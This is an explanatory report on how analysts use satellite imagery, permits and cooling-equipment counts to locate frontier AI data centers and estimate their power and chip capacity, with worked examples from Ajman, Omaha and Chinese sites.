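# Satellite imagery, grid data and power-plant construction as evidence of frontier AI clusters

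## What outside observers try to measure, and why

A frontier AI cluster is a set of linked AI chips, at one site or at sites close together, large enough to train or run the most capable models. Companies house these chips in data centers, along with the cooling and electrical equipment they need. A government that can't rely on a rival state to disclose its clusters can look at the buildings, cooling units, substations and power plants, and infer what computers are inside. Open-source analysts, who use only public or commercially sold material, can do the same. For analysts in the United States, the rival is mostly China. They can check the method on American sites, whose owners disclose some figures.

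### Chips, power and heat

AI companies use their chips for training, which builds a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. In both cases, the chips turn practically all the electricity they draw into heat. That heat is concentrated in a very small space because engineers pack the chips close together so they can exchange data quickly. A rack (a cabinet of servers a little over two metres tall) in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws more than 100, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI build-out.

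Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from a cabinet. A liquid coolant therefore runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Outdoors, one of two machines usually finishes the job. An air-cooled chiller blows air over refrigerant coils, and a cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate. Both have to stand in the open, since what they release is hot air or vapour, and both are big enough to see from orbit. (How far an owner could conceal them is a matter for later.)

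How much power is at stake? Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, worked through what was then the frontier case, a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, so the chips alone need 70 megawatts (MW). The processors, network cards and power supplies in the same servers add about 575 watts per chip. Storage, switches and other equipment add roughly another 10%:

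100,000 × (700 W + 575 W) × 1.10 ≈ 140 MW

Patel and Nishball round this up to about 150 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses the same figure for a seabed cluster of that size.

The 150 MW is IT power, the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. Cooling, power conversion and lighting come on top, and the sum is facility power. The ratio of the two capacities is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

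facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence about the particular site. The example cluster would then need between 180 and 210 MW from the grid or its own generators. Peak PUE tends to be a little higher than the PUE companies usually publish, which averages energy use over a period, because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

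All of these are capacities, and a data center rarely runs at full capacity. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis puts typical use at 50–60% for cloud computing and above 80% for AI training. Anyone comparing a satellite estimate with an electricity bill has to allow for the difference between capacity and consumption.

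These categories are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to large errors. In the H100 example, at a peak PUE of 1.4, only a third of the facility's power reaches the AI chips. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies three overheads, 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building, and gets 2.44 watts at the facility for each watt at the chip, so the chips receive about 41% of the facility's power. Companies do not always specify which kind of power they are reporting. In a stock-market filing, SpaceX gave about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster at its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI interprets this in *Colossus 2* as the power of the servers alone, which implies 239 MW of IT power once other computing equipment is included.

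Chips also differ in how much they compute, so analysts usually convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They add up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips at a site and divide by the H100's peak, 1.979 × 10¹⁵. A site capable of 2.43 × 10²⁰ operations per second therefore has about 123,000 H100e. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory, networking and software, and no one reaches the peak in practice. Patel and Nishball report that laboratories got up to 35% of it on very large H100 training runs with 8-bit arithmetic.

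### How large the largest sites are

In late November 2026 the largest known AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The American figures below come from Epoch AI's ranking, and the Chinese figures from its entries *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, dated between July and November 2026. The last column is calculated by division.

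| Site | Location | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Hebei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

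That ranking includes only known sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, and most of the sites in it are American. A larger Chinese site could be missing. Still, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Horinger as one of the largest data centers in China by AI computing capacity, and the VNET campus is somewhat larger.

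The Ulanqab campus has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 8% of its computing capacity because of its chips. Cottier and Bye note that Huawei trails Nvidia in both performance and efficiency, which they attribute to American export controls. Their main comparison, that Horinger has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, is consistent with the 1.11 million H100e that Epoch AI gave for Colossus 2 in August. With the newer figure, Horinger's share is about 5.5%.

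The ratio published in mid-November was out of date by the end of the month, which is normal in this field. Epoch AI puts the record computing capacity for a single site at 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and finds that it has doubled about every seven months since. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because each generation of chips computes more per watt. Patel and Nishball's 100,000-chip cluster would now be a fifteenth the size of the largest. Chinese plans are growing too. Epoch AI projects 700 MW at Ulanqab in 2027, and TechNode (2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is building a site in Inner Mongolia intended to eventually draw power on a gigawatt (1,000 MW) scale.

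### Four questions in a fixed order

An analyst asks where a site is, how much power it can use, how many chips it holds, and who uses it for what. The questions come in this order because each answer is used to work out the next.

Observers first locate a site and decide which buildings belong to it. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator and are close together, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. An analyst who draws a wider boundary gets a bigger cluster from the same images. Observers then estimate power, most often by counting the cooling units outside the buildings and multiplying by the capacity of each. To estimate the number of chips, they divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. They have to judge which chip is inside, because satellite images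 don't show it.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a site has 170 MW of IT power but doesn't know which chips the owner bought. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its own power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the real figure is probably between 121 and 238 MW. According to the table, each megawatt could support from about 190 H100e (Zhangbei, where Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market) to about 1,180 (Colossus 2). Even with a fairly good power estimate, multiplying these two ranges means the site could hold anywhere from 23,000 to 280,000 H100e, a twelvefold range.

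Real cases are seldom this bad. Analysts usually know something about the owner and what it could buy, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors in two steps are independent, with typical factors f₁ and f₂, the combined factor F is given by

ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)²]

If the errors are independent, an error of a factor of 1.4 in power and, say, 1.5 in computing per megawatt combine to a factor of about 1.7, rather than the 2.1 that comes from multiplying them. But independence is a strong assumption. If an analyst undercounts the fans at one campus and overcounts them at another, the mistakes tend to cancel out in a national total. If the analyst is wrong about which chip Chinese companies are installing, the estimate for every site is off in the same direction, and adding more sites does not reduce the error.

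Estimates of a site's computing capacity can depend heavily on which chips it is assumed to use. Epoch AI listed Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e in June 2026 but at 32,000 in July. The most recent satellite image in the July entry dates from December 2025, so the fourfold cut presumably came from a changed assumption about the hardware rather than a change at the site.

It is even harder to tell who uses a site and for what, since both can change while the building stays the same. In May 2026, Anthropic signed a contract for all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The chips' user changed, but their owner did not. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both owner and user of the chips, but marks both as speculative. A site's purpose is just as hard to see. The DeepSeek plan that TechNode describes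 includes at least 160,000 Huawei chips, enough to look like a training cluster from above, but the company reportedly means to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Observers can rule out a site as the sole home of a frontier training run if it is too small, but they can't conclude from size alone that a larger site is used for one.

### Why governments want the answers

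Computing capacity bounds what a rival can train in a given time. The total number of operations in a training run is roughly

operations = number of H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Running at 35% of peak for 100 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, in line with Patel and Nishball's estimate. They estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, a thirtieth as many. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform nearly 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, twelve times as many as the Ulanqab campus. The number of operations a site can perform is one of the few limits on a foreign AI program that an outsider can estimate. It is a loose bound, because a rival can train for longer, link several sites, or find methods that need fewer operations for the same result.

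Construction also gives observers advance notice of new capacity. At the American sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power, with part of that time projected. At Ulanqab, satellite images show land clearing in March 2024, and Epoch AI dates the first working building to July 2025. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that installing and connecting the equipment takes 150 days after the roof is on.

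Observers get much less warning when the builder starts from an existing building. SpaceXAI cleared land beside an existing building for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had the first cluster running by October. It reportedly built Colossus 1, in a converted factory, in 122 days. A government that counts on a year's warning is assuming that its rival will start on undeveloped land.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list remote sensing and energy monitoring among the "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods that a state can use without the other side's permission. They want "early and reliable warning signs", where "early" means before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage and "reliable" means that a violation would very probably be detected. That is a demanding standard, and most published estimates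 concern sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more modest, treating imagery as one layer of independent verification in a wider toolkit.

Deterrence requires the same information. Some strategists propose that states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, and Teague and colleagues point out that this depends on being able to locate the rival's computing. For judging whether export controls work, a country's total computing capacity matters more than the location of any one site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme (rules that make sellers check who their buyers are), or something similar, to enforce its existing policies and learn how others get around them.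 It also expresses the hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing capacity. A treaty inspector would want both the total and the locations, including those of undeclared sites.

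## Finding a site and recognising it in satellite images

Most searches start with written sources. Epoch AI finds candidates in company announcements, news stories, other people's databases and social media, and turns to satellite images once it knows roughly where to look. Its analysts learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, but they knew only the county. They scanned free satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land and zoomed in on the buildings there. The buildings looked like an Amazon data center the team had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed that the site was Amazon's. Searching for one site can also reveal others. While looking in an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus complex, the team found Amazon and Microsoft sites it hadn't known about.

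If browsing fails, the analysts go back to text to look for a street address. American local governments post many permits online, and a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. Other countries publish less, though in China local announcements and tenders (public invitations to bid for work or equipment) can fill part of the gap. For example, Epoch AI used a local government notice about a "completion acceptance filing" in September 2026 to help date the opening of one building at Huawei's Horinger campus.

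Even a good lead can leave a large area to search. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that places DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt site in Ulanqab, with partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. Ulanqab is called a city, but it covers about 54,500 square kilometres, more than Denmark. The reported size and date help narrow the search, because a gigawatt site takes up a lot of land and, if the schedule is real, earthworks should already be visible or start soon. An analyst also has to avoid mistaking the VNET campus, which is in Ulanqab too, for the DeepSeek site. Chinese rules require mapmakers to shift coordinates, so an address read off a Chinese map can be a few hundred metres from the right building in a foreign satellite image.

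### What each resolution shows

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at 10 m resolution and pass over the same place about every five days. Google Earth offers much finer images for free, but only for certain dates. To get a fine image from a particular week, an analyst can buy one from a seller's archive or pay to have a satellite take one.

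The table shows the width of some typical objects divided by the pixel size. Epoch AI measured the cooling-tower fan at a Google site in Omaha, and the other widths are round figures.

| Object | Width | Pixels at 10 m | Pixels at 50 cm | Pixels at 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data hall | 300 m | 30 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Backup generator in a container | 12 m | 1 | 24 | 40 |
| Fan on a cooling tower | 5.5 m | less than 1 | 11 | 18 |
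| Fan on an air-cooled chiller | 0.9 m | less than 1 | 2 | 3 |

At 10 m resolution, an analyst can see cleared land and new roofs but very little else. At about 50 cm, generators, substation equipment and the large fans on cooling towers become recognisable. To see the small fans on a chiller, the analyst needs 30 cm or better. Analysts count the fans because the number is an input to the power estimate.

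Coarse images are better at showing change than at showing objects. One common measure is the vegetation index NDVI, which compares the near-infrared light that leaves reflect with the red light they absorb:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Clearing a field for construction lowers its vegetation index. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov looked for this drop in Sentinel-2 images, comparing the same seasons so that winter would not be mistaken for construction. Nineteen sites showed a detectable break between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen lost at least 0.15 on the index, with a median loss of 0.35. But Janosov already knew where the data centers were, and a new warehouse on the same field would have produced the same drop. The signal is presumably weaker on the dry grassland of Inner Mongolia, where there is less vegetation to clear.

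High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is affordable for a single campus, but covering all of Ulanqab once would cost more than $800,000 even at the lowest price. Older images are easier to get than new ones, so outside analysts often work with images that are months out of date, which is a serious weakness when a building can go up within a year. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) warns that some recent American sites may not appear in the available images or maps.

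Cloud cover further lengthens the time between usable images. If a satellite passes every five days and the sky over the site is clear one time in five, the average wait for a usable image is 5 / 0.2 = 25 days. Cloud is a bigger problem in Guizhou, a data-center hub in the south-west and one of the cloudiest provinces in China, than in Inner Mongolia, which is dry.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Steel frames and walls return strong echoes, and an analyst can compare passes to see roughly when a structure went up. The images are grainy and have no natural colour, so they are a poor substitute for photographs in telling a chiller from a generator. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the sensors whose value for tracking data centers researchers still have to assess. Google offers a global dataset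 that combines optical, radar and other measurements into a numerical description of each patch of ground. The dataset is largely free of gaps from cloud, but its 10 m pixels are too coarse to show cooling equipment.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Data halls and warehouses look similar from above because both are big buildings with flat, usually pale roofs. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that even the main building at Colossus 1 might not be identifiable without the equipment around it. Trucks and loading bays along a building's edges, with nothing else beside the walls, suggest a warehouse.

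Epoch AI looks for three features in combination:

- Cooling units on the roof or around the building. These are rectangular boxes with fans on top, which sometimes look like dark holes. A cooling tower has one or a few large fans, while an air-cooled chiller has many small ones.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, in a regular row along the building. They look like shipping containers without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks sticking up.
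- A substation. In the United States this is usually a grey slab covered with metal frames, boxes and cables. In China a plain rectangular building often covers it, and the giveaway is the power lines that run to it.

Each of these features is common by itself. Factories have substations, and hospitals have chillers and backup generators. It is much rarer to find dozens of cooling units and a long row of generators around one windowless hall with its own high-voltage supply.

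The features also vary by country and owner, so a checklist based on American sites needs adjusting. Indoor substations are common in the Emirates and China, partly because of the heat. At Horinger, Huawei also keeps the backup generators in an enclosure in front of each building, so two of the three features are partly under cover there. Amazon's standard data center is harder to recognise because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI recognises these buildings by their resemblance to other Amazon buildings, which works only for an owner whose designs are already known. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as more power goes into each rack.

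Architecture can mislead too. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* describes Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou, as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge. Anyone scanning for plain white boxes could mistake it for a resort or a university. It is also possible to attribute a neighbour's equipment to a data center by mistake, since a substation beside the fence may serve a different plant.

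In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that satellites may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, that cooling is the most likely way to do it, and that images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. The last judgement may be slightly too strong. At Horinger, workers began clearing three zones at the same time, and Epoch AI says that the west and south zones later got the cooling capacity typical of AI work while the north zone did not. But this is an inference from the density of cooling, which doesn't identify what the computers do.

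### Construction stages and the Ajman case

A data center is easiest to recognise during construction, which changes large areas of ground in a fairly regular order. The Federation of American Scientists lists site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing and cladding, followed by cooling, ventilation and substations, and finally commissioning. An image from the foundation stage is especially useful because the layout of the floor may show where the rows of racks will stand, which gives a rough idea of how many racks the hall will hold. The roof later hides the floor, so an analyst who finds the site after that can see the layout only if a satellite happened to take a high-resolution image earlier.

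The order of construction isn't fixed. At the VNET campus in Ulanqab, Epoch AI found one building with all of its chillers in place and its roof still unfinished. The dates are often imprecise as well. Epoch AI lists two high-resolution images of Alibaba's Zhangbei site. The chillers on the second group of buildings were almost installed on 17 September 2025 and looked complete on 23 December, so the work ended at some point in those 97 days.

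The best published example of how much satellite images can add to an owner's press releases is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists followed it from May 2024 to November 2025 using only free images. The builder, Khazna, planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW, on a footprint of 100,000 square metres, which is about 1,000 pixels at Sentinel-2's resolution.

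An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced yards and some temporary white storage units on the site. No one had announced a data center there yet, and nothing in the image suggests one. On 15 October, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line across the disturbed soil. A higher-resolution image from November shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

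Satellite images give less support to Khazna's next claim, made on 21 April 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end of the hall. That image alone doesn't rule out the claim, because a builder can do a lot in 18 days, but later images make it unlikely. In late May and June the builders were still covering the dark base layer with what look like concrete slabs. On 22 August, four months after the announcement, the metal framing was only nearing completion and part of the eastern end was still open.

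The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". This limits the finding, because an image can contradict a claim only as far as the claim has a definite meaning. Khazna's timetable also slipped. In October 2024 it promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and completion within 15 months. The April 2025 statement, which overstated the steelwork, gave a much more believable date of December 2026 for completing the first phase. That is 26 months after the October announcement and within the 18 to 30 months that the Federation considers normal.

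The case suggests that a government could use satellite images to track construction at a rival's known site, but would have more trouble finding an unknown one. Free images were enough to show that the company's claims were ahead of construction. However, the analyst already knew the location and could return to the May 2024 image knowing what the two fenced yards would become.

### Searching without an address

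The best-known attempt to automate the search is an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained no other sites below 10 MW, so the classifier's real detection limit could be anywhere from just above 3.2 MW to the size of the smallest site it found.

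The perfect score above the line is also weaker than it sounds. If a detector finds all n of the sites in a test, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to 26% for 10 sites and 6% for 50. Koopmanschap and Barten give no total for Clymer's sample and acknowledge that their threshold is based on this single analysis.

The cooling equipment gives them an independent reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Cooling towers and large chiller plants are only economical above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI facility fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building therefore stands out. A 1 MW facility uses the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket,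 and a 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The argument is less clear-cut for the many large AI sites that use air-cooled chillers instead of towers, but a site that needs hundreds of chillers is still easy to notice.

By this estimate, 10 MW supports about 10,000 H100e, less than 1% of Colossus 2's total. A frontier AI cluster at one site needs far more than 10 MW, so small size is not what makes it hard to find.

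The trouble is the number of other buildings. OpenStreetMap, a public map database, holds the outlines of more than 64 million buildings in the United States. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* started from known addresses, picked out the outline that contained each one and then checked in an image that the building could plausibly be a data center. A search without addresses has to run the other way, from all the outlines to the few that matter. If there are N data centers among M other buildings, and the software flags a share h of the data centers and a share f of the rest, then

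share of alarms that are real = hN / (hN + fM)

Suppose that 1,000 of the 64 million buildings are data centers above 10 MW, which is generous, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 for the whole world. If the software finds all of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other buildings, it flags about 65,000 buildings, of which only 1.5% are data centers above 10 MW. For half of the flagged buildings to be such data centers, the software could wrongly flag no more than one in 64,000 of the others.

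If an analyst using the same software has read that a company is building in a particular county with 50 large construction sites, the expected number of false alarms is 0.05, and an alarm is about 95% likely to be right. The alarm is more reliable because the news story narrowed the search. This is why the Federation of American Scientists can consider satellite images excellent for tracking data centers but badly suited to finding them from scratch.

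A sensible national search would therefore go in stages. Software would first search free images for large new structures, perhaps by comparing pictures taken a year apart, and analysts would then buy high-resolution images of only the candidates it found. At the lowest price, one pass of high-resolution images over all of China, about 9.6 million square kilometres, would cost $144 million. If the first stage left 10,000 candidates of one square kilometre each, images of them would cost $150,000, though minimum order sizes could raise that. A government with its own imaging satellites doesn't pay by the square kilometre, but it still needs to rank its candidates because people have to check them.

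Software can now search a whole country in high-resolution satellite images. Researchers at Peking University and Alibaba trained software on 7.56 terabytes of images with pixels under a metre, covering 1,915 Chinese counties, and mapped 319,972 solar installations and 91,609 wind turbines, according to Blockport's *China maps 319,972 solar sites and 91,609 turbines with AI*. Data centers are harder to detect this way. Solar panels look much the same everywhere, and software can learn from hundreds of thousands of installations, whereas Epoch AI listed 75 AI data centers across three continents in August 2026. A few thousand false alarms would barely affect an inventory of solar sites, but they would far outnumber the real sites in a list of frontier AI clusters.

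No one appears to have published a search of this kind for data centers yet. In 2026 the Federation called automated detection "primarily conceptual", which understates Clymer's classifier but fairly describes national searches. The commercial services mostly watch sites that someone has already listed. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of American data-center projects, says it covers more than 95% of the capacity on a list kept by the data company IIR. For $25,000 a year, it will also monitor 50 sites of a customer's choosing. In 2026 SynMax admitted that it had overlooked construction at a listed project whose land was bare by January and whose first structures appeared on 24 June. The site covered much less ground than a typical 40 MW project, and the early work fell below the company's detection threshold.

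Google's merged dataset may be the most promising starting point for a broader search, since software can search it for places that resemble known examples. Google reports using it to detect landscape change and find agricultural facilities, among other things, but not to find data centers. The dataset also comes out only once a year, which is slow for an industry that can equip an existing building in a few months. A search for new roofs would probably have missed Colossus 1, which was installed in a former factory.

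## Estimating electrical power from cooling equipment

The best outside measure of a data center's power is its cooling equipment. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site that can remove 100 MW of heat can run a little under 100 MW of computers. The owner needs enough cooling to keep the chips from overheating and has little reason to buy much more.

Other signs visible from outside are less closely tied to power than cooling equipment is. Owners often size backup generators to carry the whole data center, but Epoch AI warns that some sites have much less backup than their peak load, and that this is increasingly common among the largest. Epoch AI considers a known chip count more reliable than a count of cooling units, but a rival state's companies seldom publish their chip counts.

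### What the equipment looks like

All the common outdoor units blow air past something hot, but they differ in whether they evaporate water and whether they contain a refrigeration system. The capacities below are for large models and come from *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025).

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with a grid of small fans | Up to 2 MW with 18 fans |
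| Dry cooler | Much the same | Up to 2 MW with more than 20 fans |
| Air-cooled condenser | Fans over coils; can pass for a chiller or a cooling tower | Depends on the number and size of fans |
| Cooling tower | Block with one large fan per cell | About 7–8 MW per large cell |

An air-cooled chiller is a complete refrigeration system, with the compressor inside its housing. A dry cooler has no compressor. Its fans blow outdoor air across a coil carrying water, so the water can never get colder than the air. An air-cooled condenser is the outdoor part of a refrigeration system, and the rest of the system is inside the building.

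In a cooling tower, a fan draws air through a porous filling wet with warm water. One large tower cell removes as much heat as nearly 70 of the small fans on an air-cooled chiller. Many towers serve water-cooled chillers, which usually stand indoors and can handle 15 to 20 MW each. An analyst doesn't need to see these chillers, because their heat leaves through the towers. Some sites use both towers and air-cooled chillers, as the Federation of American Scientists points out at Colossus 1.

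Because a cooling-tower fan indicates much more power than a chiller fan, the analyst has to identify the type of equipment before counting fans. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

### From fans to megawatts

Manufacturers publish the capacity and dimensions of their products. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of them and fitted a regression that predicts a unit's capacity from its visible features: type, number of fans, fan diameter and floor space. For air-cooled chillers, Epoch AI uses the number of fans, and it has a separate model for cooling towers.

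Fan counts work because moving air is what carries the heat away:

heat removed per second = mass of air per second × specific heat of air × rise in air temperature

If two chillers have similar fans and warm the air by a similar amount, the one with twice as many fans removes about twice as much heat. In a cooling tower, heat removal also depends on the volume of the fill, and the tower's floor area is a rough proxy for that volume.

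The capacity of one unit then leads to the IT power of the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the facility power.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Suppose this equipment adds 0.1 MW for every megawatt of IT power. The cooling units then have to remove 1.1 MW, so the overhead is 1.1. The cooling units also use electricity. The 2 MW chiller in the table draws 0.5 MW on a 35°C day, so removing 1.1 MW takes about 0.28 MW, and the facility draws 1.38 MW for each megawatt of computing. That is close to the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most companies. Evaporating water takes less electricity than running chillers, so sites with cooling towers tend to have a lower PUE.

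*Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, by Barth, Menberg and colleagues, applied the same approach as Epoch AI to all of Manhattan to help energy planners, after first testing it on equipment of known capacity. The estimated total for 36 air-cooled chillers on a German research campus was 7.7% too high, and errors on single chillers averaged 18.5% of capacity. Estimates for cooling towers were less accurate. The total for 596 towers in Manhattan was 23% too high, and errors on single towers averaged 48%.

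The 23% is more worrying. Independent errors would nearly have cancelled out over 596 towers, so the regression itself must have been biased upward. Barth and colleagues could correct it because New York State keeps a register of cooling towers. An analyst studying Inner Mongolia has no such register and would not easily notice if the regression were inaccurate for the cooling-tower models that Chinese companies buy.

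### A worked example: Google's buildings in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its method with a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Its picture shows one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and it gives the model's output as 210.5 MW of cooling. As a check, it cites a permit document that puts the flow of water through the towers at 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers commonly count 3 gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts:

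144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The model and the permit agree to within 1%, but the permit figure covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from the state's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers, seven at each building, with 28 cells in total. Each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute, or about 7.6 MW. The seven towers at one building therefore handle 72,240 gallons a minute, or 106 MW.

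The 210.5 MW is much more likely to be the model's output for both buildings, with the caption mentioning only one, than an estimate for one building that is twice too high. Divided among 28 fans, it comes to 7.5 MW each, in line with the table above, whereas 14 fans would have to handle 15 MW each, which is far too much for their size. Ontiveros and colleagues also describe a group of Google data centers where 28 such cells serve about 200 MW of computers. Epoch AI's current entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists just 79 MW of IT power for each building.

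Estimating electrical power in this example requires choosing the two ratios, peak PUE and cooling overhead. Epoch AI's default peak PUE for Google is 1.2. The heat to be removed should lie between IT power and facility power, so the cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2. The table below uses 1.1.

| Assumption for one building | Cooling (MW) | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
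| Seven towers, 210.5 MW as in the caption | 210.5 | 191 | 230 |
| Seven towers, flow from the permit | 106 | 96 | 115 |
| Same flow per tower, one of the seven a spare | 91 | 82 | 99 |

The last row is closest to Epoch AI's 79 MW, which means 95 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2. If those figures are right, the cooling equipment must have some spare capacity, because a building that draws 95 MW can't produce 106 MW of heat.

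The backup generators provide a separate check. The first building has 34 large diesel generators and seven smaller ones, and the fact sheet lists how much fuel energy each can burn per hour. If they convert 40% of that energy into electricity, which is typical for large diesels, together they can supply about 119 MW. That is easily enough for either of the lower rows and about half of what the top row would need.

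Permits also include equipment that nobody has installed. Google's site had permission for 136 of the large generators when the regulator's 2025 fact sheet listed 67. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's July 2026 public notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC* (the permit holder's name), proposed allowing another 24 two-cell towers. At the same flow per cell, they would add about 360 MW of cooling, so counting them as built would badly overstate the site's capacity.

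### Where the errors come from

According to Epoch AI, specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can range from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the temperatures and flows at which it runs (its operating point), though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The 2 MW chiller's rating, for example, applies when outdoor air is 35°C and water enters at 30°C and leaves at 20°C.

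A dry cooler's capacity depends roughly on how much hotter the water is than the air. On a 35°C day, the same machine sheds about twice as much heat with water at 45°C as with water at 40°C, because the water is 10 degrees hotter than the air rather than 5. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin systems can run on water at 45°C, according to *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026). As owners install chips that tolerate warmer water, the same row of fans can serve more of them, and a formula fitted to cooler water will underestimate their power.

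Even the Omaha permit requires an assumption of this kind, because it gives a flow of water and not an amount of heat. The conversion assumes that the towers cool the water by about 5.6°C, and each degree more or less changes the result by 19 MW per building. The result also depends on how cooling is defined. Barth and colleagues count the same 3 gallons a minute as 3.51 kilowatts instead of 4.4, because they measure the cooling delivered indoors and leave out the heat added by the chillers' compressors. By their convention, the seven towers provide 85 MW of cooling.

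Fan speed is another unknown, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Airflow rises in proportion to a fan's speed, but the power the fan draws rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower uses 27% less electricity. An owner may buy extra fans and run them all slowly to save power. In an image, those fans look the same as ones bought to cool additional computers.

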